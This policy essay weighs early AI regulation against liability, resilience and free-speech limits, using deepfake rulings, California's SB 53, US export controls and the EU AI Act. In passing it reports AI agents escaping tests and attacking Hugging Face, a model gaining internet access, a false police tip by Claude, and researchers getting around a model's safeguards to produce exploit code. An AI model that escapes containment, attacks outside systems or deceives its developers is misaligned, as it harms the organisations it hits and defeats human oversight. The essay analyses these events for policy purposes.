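AI developers could face similar incentives. A developer sells access to one model to thousands of companies, some of which use it for medicine or law. If courts made the developer pay for every mistake in those companies' products, the developer might forbid the riskiest uses. The companies building on the model would lose the most, as implant makers did.

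The 35% figure does not apply to AI, though. Implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business, so leaving that market cost them little. An AI developer would lose more by abandoning a whole field, and it can monitor how customers use the model or correct a fault after release. DuPont could do neither once a surgeon had put an implant in a patient's jaw. Patent counts also include bad ideas, and some of the implants that were never developed may have been as harmful as Vitek's.

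The finding concerns liability, which many economists prefer to early rules because it leaves companies free to innovate. Anyone who cites it against early regulation must therefore accept that liability, the usual alternative, can also discourage innovation. In 1998 the US Congress addressed this problem by protecting most suppliers of implant materials from liability lawsuits while leaving implant makers liable. A law on AI could similarly hold responsible whichever company is best able to prevent the harm.

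Safety concerns can also encourage invention. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that publicity about CT scanners that had given patients too much radiation led to more patents on ways to reduce the dose. An early rule could have a similar effect if it sets a safety target and lets companies decide how to meet it, but probably not if it prescribes one method.

### Accepting some harm

Even a well-designed rule may restrict uses that benefit far more people than they hurt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October 2026 that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. He would not trade those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He makes an exception for the gravest dangers, including a serious loss of human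 control over AI.

This is a reasonable starting point, because societies already accept deaths from cars and medicines. But with AI, the people who accept the risk are often not the ones harmed. A hospital patient whose records are stolen may never have used the model that helped the thief. Altman's company also profits from broad access, so the public has a reason to want a say in how much harm is acceptable, even if he is right.

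OpenAI's *Our principles* promises users "very broad latitude" and also accepts a responsibility to minimise harm. These aims conflict whenever a request could serve both a defender and an attacker. Altman's exception for the worst risks does not fully resolve the conflict. A biological attack would be misuse by a person rather than a loss of control, but it could be just as disastrous.

His position is easier to apply to scams than to weapons, because banks can repay fraud victims and companies can adjust their safeguards as they learn. If a weapon caused damage that nobody could repair, a policy of accepting some harm in advance may mean accepting all of that damage.

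### Large companies and powerful governments

Rules with a fixed cost favour large companies. If an independent safety assessment costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on the assessment, while one with $20 million spends 25%. The smaller company may have to sell itself to a competitor. Large companies therefore have a selfish reason to support some rules, alongside any sincere concern about safety.

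A rule can avoid much of the harm to competition by exempting smaller developers. Altman told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic still differed significantly on regulation, and that he disagreed with people who want one laboratory to hold AI and share the gains. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company's proposed rules cover only frontier models. Ball wrote in 2024 that building such a model already cost billions of dollars, so a $5 million assessment would hardly affect who can compete. The objection is stronger against rules that cover every business using AI.

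If regulation did leave fewer developers, it could worsen some of the political harms it was meant to prevent. More voters would get their information from the same model, so more of them would receive the same slant. A would-be dictator would have fewer companies to win over. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), Altman warned in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. But markets can become concentrated without regulation, especially when entry costs billions. Limits on mergers or a duty to give outside researchers access would address concentration more directly than going without safety rules would.

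Governments may also abuse the power to restrict AI. If officials have to approve each chatbot, they can delay one that criticises the president. The delay could be hard to challenge if officials base it on secret evidence about safety.

In one reported case, an order affected more people than it targeted. *Beyond Mythos*, by the security training company Immersive Labs, says that on 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, citing a narrow way around their safeguards. Anthropic then disabled the models for all customers, including companies that used them for defence. Immersive Labs opposed the order and sells security services, so its account may leave out the government's best reasons.

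But governments do not need an AI law to have such power. Ball points out that the US government could invoke the Defense Production Act to seize the computers, intellectual property "and even the office furniture" of every leading laboratory. He offers this as a reason not to worry about waiting, but it is also a reason to write rules early. A law can define what counts as a danger, require officials to publish their reasons and let companies appeal, while emergency powers usually leave officials more discretion.

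Limits on a regulator's power work only where courts and legislatures are willing to enforce them. If early regulation created an AI safety agency, a government that already ignores its courts could use it against its critics. Rules that depend on an AI system's measured hacking ability are harder to abuse this way than rules about political content, because outsiders can repeat the measurement.

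### Deepfake laws and political speech

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, condemned it and signed two laws against election deepfakes that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

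One of the laws, AB 2839, covered realistic fake audio or video likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Judges have since limited several laws of this kind:

| Law | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | No deceptive election media; labels on parody | Struck down in August 2025 |
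| California AB 2655 | Platforms remove reported deepfakes | Struck down in August 2025; California appealed |
| Minnesota (2023) | No deepfakes meant to influence elections | Still in force in February 2026 while lawsuits continued |
| Montana | Disclosure on deepfake campaign material | Blocked for two challengers in September 2026 |

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839, the state's law on election deepfakes. Judge John Mendez found that deepfakes threaten elections, citing the fake Biden calls before the New Hampshire primary, and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. But under the First Amendment, a state that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and he ruled that AB 2839 did not.

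AB 2839 fell well short of that. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but allowed fakes that flattered one, which the judge considered viewpoint discrimination. It let almost anyone who received a deceptive video sue for damages, even if the video had not harmed them, so a politician's supporters could have used lawsuits to wear down critics. Parody was legal only with a label, and Kohls's lawyers said the required label was too large to fit on his videos.

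The judge also objected that the law "attempts to stifle speech before it occurs or actually harms anyone", since a video only had to be reasonably likely to do damage for the law to cover it. This objection conflicts directly with pre-emptive regulation, which aims to stop a fake before it misleads voters. American courts generally want proof of a specific harm before they let the state punish a false statement.

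AB 2655 failed for a different reason. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez ruled for the challengers, including Elon Musk's company X. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *The Babylon Bee v. Bonta* (2026), the ruling relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026. The appeals court could therefore decide the case on platform law without ruling on how far a state may restrict deepfakes.

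Minnesota's law has so far survived on procedural grounds. An appeals court let the state keep enforcing it because a legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X's separate challenge met an early setback because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025).

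Montana's case is more worrying for regulators because its law required disclosure instead of banning deepfakes (Ambarian, 2026, *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*). A federal judge found that the restrictions probably violate the First Amendment (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). The ruling's direct effect is narrow, since it protects a former legislator and a political committee during the 2026 election (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*). But it suggests that requiring a label instead of imposing a ban doesn't guarantee that a law will survive a First Amendment challenge.

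Supporters of regulation can respond by proposing narrower laws, and Mendez suggested several. A state could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote. It could punish fakes that actually cause intimidation or interfere with voting, or allow only candidates harmed by a fake to sue. A law of this kind might well have covered the Biden calls, which implied that Democrats who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. It would probably not cover the ad that attributed invented words about Jesus to James Talarico, unless he could prove something like defamation.

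Whether the remaining fakes need a law depends on how well other people can correct them. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly and stay in people's minds. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X's users add corrections to posts, and to the chatbot Grok. Mendez found that California had not shown such alternatives to be inadequate. The Brennan Center later found that most of the chatbots it tested could not recognise AI-made media, which weakens the case for relying on them. Community Notes may do better, but only if a correction appears before most people have seen the fake.

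Nonpolitical deepfakes are easier to regulate. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought that a Minnesota law against AI-generated intimate images had a stronger case than California's election law because it does not target political speech. The free-speech objection also has little bearing on rules about hacking or biological weapons, but it has already defeated some of the broadest early US rules on election deepfakes.

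### Rivals abroad

A country that restricts its own developers may let a rival overtake it. Its own citizens would still face attacks that use foreign models, but would have weaker AI to defend against them. An authoritarian rival might also gain a military advantage or set the technical standards that other countries follow.

The benefit of a national restriction depends on how much dangerous work it ends and how much it moves elsewhere. Suppose a country's developers create a share $s$ of the world's risk. A strict rule pushes a fraction $f$ of the risky work abroad, where it is $k$ times as dangerous, and ends the rest. World risk then falls by

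$$s(1-fk).$$

If $s$ is 70% and $f$ is 40%, world risk falls by 42% when foreign developers are equally careful ($k=1$), but by only 14% when the work is twice as dangerous abroad. If the work is three times as dangerous abroad, the rule increases world risk by 14%. The objection is therefore correct for some values, but only when much of the work moves abroad and foreign developers are much less careful.

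Many early rules would push little AI development abroad. Having to report incidents or protect whistleblowers is unlikely to make a company leave its home country. Rules that require developers to guard their models against theft can preserve a country's lead. Domestic rules also prevent some harm at home, whatever foreign rivals do. For example, OpenAI had left its monitors off when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and no foreign competitor had made it do so.

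Foreign governments also have their own reasons for caution. Ball observes that Hamas or the Chinese government would have little fear of a lawsuit from California's attorney general, but he also doubts that China would want a catastrophically dangerous model to exist, since it would threaten China as much as anyone. This shared interest could support an agreement on weapons or loss of control, but it is less useful for hacking because each state may want that ability for itself.

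Some developers also favor slowing down. Stanciuc reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow its improvement of AI models, and that Altman backed the call the same day. Their agreement does not bind companies in other countries, and it involves little sacrifice until one of the two has to give up a lead.

The value of a lead in AI is also disputed. A large lead could help a country defend its networks, but it could also make a nuclear rival fear losing its ability to retaliate after a first strike. The leading country would then need enough of a lead to be safe without appearing to prepare an attack. A lead from restricting the publication of model weights may also be short. If a foreign laboratory would publish an equally capable model eight months later, a domestic ban gains at most about eight months, and its value depends on how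 defenders use that time.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They would put effort into helping those who defend against AI's harms, and want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are sceptical of policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

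One argument against early regulation is that some misuse is easier to stop outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The recipient's email provider can check the sender, look for suspicious links and block the message, whether a person or a model wrote it. Restrictions on models can also create a single point of failure. If a society relies on a few companies to keep dangerous abilities locked away and never prepares for them itself, one leak can leave it exposed.

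The essay appeared a year before some of the strongest evidence against its gradual view of AI, at least in computer security. In April 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By December, newer models had taken over AISI's hardest test network in hours. Even if organisations adopt AI slowly, attackers can start using it sooner.

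These results also make resilience more urgent. The World Economic Forum's *Cyber resilience was always the goal. Frontier AI makes it urgent* (2026) expects AI to find and test any significant flaw exposed to the internet within a short time, whoever discovers it first. If so, an organisation has little reason to hope that attackers will overlook its old software. The NCSC's finding that established good practice would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen also supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

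Critics reply that defence is harder than attack. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, reports a warning from AISI and other experts that defenders must patch everything because attackers need to succeed only once. If an organisation has 200 flaws and fixes each with 99% reliability, it has only a 13% chance of fixing them all ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$).

But one remaining flaw need not cause a disaster. A resilient organisation also limits what an intruder can reach, watches for unusual behaviour and keeps backups. If an attacker has to get past four independent barriers and has a 50% chance at each, the attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each barrier to 80%, the attack succeeds about 41% of the time. AISI's tests of long attacks are therefore more troubling than the number of published flaws, because they show that models can chain many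 steps together. The tests do not yet show that models can do so against people who are actively defending a network.

Resilience works better against some dangers than others. A company can restore deleted files from a backup, and a state can protect its ability to retaliate by hiding submarines. But a new disease would spread while governments were still making vaccines, and the deaths could not be reversed. Resilience can reduce the number of victims of a biological weapon, but it is a poor substitute for preventing AI from giving the most dangerous help to people who want to build one.

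Someone also has to pay for resilience before an attack. Customers bear much of the cost of insecure software, so a government that wants resilience will probably have to require it. Secure software standards and compulsory backups are pre-emptive regulation too, but they apply to the businesses that AI could harm instead of the companies that build AI.

Restricting models and building resilience can support each other, because a delayed release gives organisations time to repair their systems. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos was meant to provide that time, but VulnCheck's review found that repairs were slow. A few months' delay will do little for a hospital that cannot afford to replace its old equipment.

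## What early rules require and how they have worked

A government that makes companies report accidents needs to know only which companies build powerful AI. To delay a release, it also has to know that a particular model is dangerous, and to license models, it has to decide how safe they must be. The table starts with the rules that require the least knowledge.

| Rule | Who acts, and when | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
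|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | The developer, at release or after an incident | A second accident of the same kind | The developer does not notice the incident, or nobody acts on the report |
| Conditional commitment | The developer, once a model shows a stated capability | Use of that capability without the promised safeguard | The condition is vague, or tests miss the capability |
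| Testing before release | The developer or outside testers, when a model is nearly ready | Release of a model with a danger that tests can find | The model behaves differently in tests, or the test itself does harm |
| Limited release | The developer or a government, when a model has a dangerous skill | Widespread misuse while defenders prepare | Defenders lose access, or a rival releases an equal model |
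| Licensing | A regulator, before each release | Release of any model below a set standard | Nobody agrees on the standard, or officials abuse it |
| Moratorium | Developers or governments, when they doubt that work can continue safely | Harm from the paused work | Others carry on, or nobody fixes anything during the pause |

A moratorium is an unusual early rule because a government can stop all work without knowing which danger it fears. But a moratorium also gives up all the benefits of that work, so it needs the strongest evidence that stopping is worthwhile.

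### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ calculations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous as an expensive one.

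The hardest part of SB 1047 was deciding what counted as an unreasonable risk, since no agreed test existed. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later and which took effect in January 2026, mostly avoids requiring that judgment. Large developers have to publish a policy on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

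SB 53 also makes some conditional commitments binding. If a company's policy promises extra safeguards once a model can help someone make a weapon, the company has to keep that promise. It can still rewrite the policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore can't be used against a company for promising very little.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so Claude's false police tip would almost certainly not count. Lawyers could argue either way about the attack on Hugging Face. One clause covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

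California's 15-day deadline would not have helped much with the police tip either, because it starts only when the company discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and about ten more to tell the police, which is within the limit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows only 72 hours, which would have cut about a week from a delay of more than eleven weeks. To shorten the rest of the delay, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents.

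It is too early to tell how well SB 53's reporting works. The law keeps incident reports out of public records, and the state does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### Federal law and attempts to override the states

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law in its place. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) reports that House members from both parties have proposed such a law, the FRONTIER Act.

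The federal government has also tried to weaken state laws. After the Senate rejected a ban on them in July 2025, Trump issued an executive order in December that told the Commerce Department to list excessively burdensome ones. The administration considered using federal funding to pressure states that kept them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so these laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

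Developers disagree about whether Congress should override state AI laws. Gao reports that OpenAI wants one national standard to replace them. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wants California, New York and Illinois to pass similar laws first, and would then ask Congress to adopt the result. Anthropic opposes an override unless the federal law is at least as strong. An advantage of Lehane's plan is that Congress would copy rules states had already tried. But if Congress overrode the state laws before agreeing on a replacement, even SB 53's modest duties would disappear.

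### A secret test for hacking ability

The Trump administration became more cautious in 2026 as models got better at hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

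The order also requires agencies to help defenders by setting up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, and by making it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools. This addresses the problem of organisations that cannot protect themselves, although the order provides no new money.

Officials finished the AI framework by the August deadline but would not publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified, though its tests and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published.

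The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

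Keeping the questions secret makes the test harder to cheat, but that does not justify hiding the procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The government has also published no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The paper recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. This would take extra time, but the centres already have the necessary staff and secure buildings.

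The framework also has a large gap. According to Gao, two people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August confirmed that the government would not test open-weight models for now. Testing before release matters most for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models, which they think increase competition and help defenders. Those benefits are a reason not to ban open models, but a 30-day test would reduce them very little.

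Companies may not feel free to refuse even a voluntary test. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically decline once the White House considers a model a security risk. Two events in June support her view.

### Limits on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted defenders. The export controls on foreign users came three days later. Anthropic could not check nationalities in time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

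The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tested could write the same code. If those results are right, attackers could already get this help from other models, so the order did not protect anyone from it.

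Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government's side is mostly missing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. In August, five Democratic senators were still questioning the basis for the controls.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

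The controls may have sped up that repair, but they were a disruptive way to get it, because they took a defensive tool away from defenders for two weeks. A private warning with a short deadline could probably have produced the same filter, with a shutdown to follow if Anthropic failed to act. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

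Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the Trump administration asked it to limit access at first to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. The preview opened to around 20 companies on 26 June. Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

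OpenAI complied, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". Altman told staff that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible, The Information reported. The model was widely released in July. OpenAI's customers lost less than Anthropic's had, because nobody had yet built anything on the model. This is an advantage of acting before a release rather than a few days after it.

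Both measures restrict who may buy a model, so they do not protect the public from a model that escapes before it goes on sale. They could not have prevented July's attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an internal research model.

### Licences

Under a licensing rule, a developer may not release a model until a regulator approves it. Licensing suits dangers that officials can measure against a clear standard. No such standard exists for general-purpose models, and neither the US order nor the EU's AI Act requires a licence for them.

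China's rules come closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The same rules require the services' output to uphold "core socialist values". Officials can therefore use one procedure to check both a model's safety and its politics, which is the danger critics of licensing warn about.

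Approving GPT-5.6's customers one at a time also resembled licensing, but it was not based on a law. A company that loses a licence can usually appeal, but OpenAI had received only a request, so it had no formal decision to challenge.

### Pauses and declarations

OpenAI has twice paused some of its own work after agents got out of control. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

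OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The first review covers internal use, which rules about release leave out. The company could act within days because it knew its own systems and needed nobody's permission. But it also decided for itself when to resume, and the September incident came about a month after the first pause, so a pause does not guarantee that a company fixes its containment.

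A pause by one company also leaves its competitors free to continue, so some governments want common rules. In the Paris Call of 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 in 2027. None of these three initiatives yet places any obligation on developers.

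### The EU's AI Act

The EU has gone furthest in making early rules binding. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

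The first real test of these powers concerns the agents that attacked outside organisations. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the breaches, including whether any organisations in the EU were affected. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

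The Commission may find that the Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers therefore dispute how far the Act reaches. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

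The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays in the laboratory, since a university should not need to file paperwork for every model it tries out. It makes much less sense once an agent runs code on another company's servers. A narrower exemption that ended when a system reached outsiders' computers would protect ordinary research and still leave the accidents of 2026 subject to the rules.

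The Act's stricter duties for "high-risk" uses, including AI that helps run critical infrastructure and AI meant to influence how people vote, have not started. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to comply.

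The postponement shows that legislators can correct an early rule they consider unworkable, which critics often doubt. It also means that the EU's main safeguards for AI in elections will not apply to any vote before December 2027. Even then, they will not cover a general chatbot that accidentally gives slanted voting advice, because they apply only to systems meant to influence votes.

### A ban that followed the harm

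The same amendment also banned nudification apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Unlike rules written before harm occurs, this one came after many people had already suffered from such images, and legislators knew exactly what they wanted to stop. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

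The new AI Act ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as AI-made child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI. The main advantage of waiting for harm to occur before regulating is that the rules can be clearer. A court can decide far more easily whether an image shows an identifiable person without consent than whether a model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

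Although the ban responds to harm that had already occurred, it requires developers of new products to act before their own systems hurt anyone. Companies may not sell an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards against creating such material, for example software that detects abuse (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

### From first harm to enforcement

Reactive rules can take a long time. DeepNude, an early nudification app, appeared in June 2019, seven and a half years before the EU's ban applied.

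| Measure | Starting point | Official action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US controls on Fable 5 | Release on 9 June 2026, with no reported harm | Export controls, 12 June 2026 | 3 days |
| EU inquiry into escaped agents | Attacks that began on 9 July 2026 | Requests for information, October 2026 | About 3 months |
| EU ban on nudification apps | DeepNude, June 2019 | Ban applies, December 2026 | About 7 years 5 months |
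| EU duties for high-risk AI | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | First duties apply, December 2027 | About 6 years 7 months |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the nudification ban. Several countries already had laws against sharing nudified images, and the problem was much smaller in 2019. The ban took only about 11 months if the count starts with the wave of sexualised images that users made with Grok around New Year 2026. Legislators saved time by adding the ban to an amendment already under way.

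Governments acted fastest when they already had the power they needed. The export controls took days because the United States already had an export law, and the Commission could question OpenAI within months because the AI Act was in force. New laws took years, whether they were proposed before the harm or after it. The time between the Commission's proposal and the start of the high-risk duties will be almost as long as the time between DeepNude and the start of the nudification ban. These delays are another reason to build institutions early.

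Regulating quickly also has drawbacks. The fastest measure in the table had the least public evidence behind it, and the government reversed it within three weeks.

### What the record can show

Nobody reported a catastrophic attack with Fable 5 while it was switched off, but there might not have been one anyway. Suppose the chance of a serious attack in those 18 days would have been 5% with the model available, and that the shutdown reduced it to zero. A quiet 18 days was then certain if the shutdown worked, and 95% likely if it made no difference. One quiet period can hardly distinguish between the two. It would take about 58 such shutdowns, all of them quiet, before luck became an unlikely explanation:

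$$0.95^{58} \approx 5\%.$$

Counting incidents can make a good rule look bad. If 100 incidents occur in a year and companies disclose 20% of them, the public hears of 20. If a reporting law then cuts the true number to 80 and raises the share disclosed to 60%, the public hears of 48, more than twice as many, although fewer incidents occurred. Comparing restricted models with unrestricted ones has a similar problem, because governments tend to restrict the models that worry them most.

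The burdens of early rules are easier to see. Anthropic's customers know how long they went without Fable, and programmers notice when its new filter rejects a harmless request. The record from 2024 to 2026 is therefore better evidence of the rules' burdens and gaps than of how much harm they prevented. The record is also short, since California has one year of experience with SB 53 and the Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for four months.

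Some safeguards can be tested on past events. OpenAI had kept records of what its agents did, so it could estimate when its newer monitors would have caught the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator could ask other developers to keep such records, then use them to check which proposed rules would have caught an incident in time. This would work for most accidents with agents, but not for a nuclear crisis or a coup.
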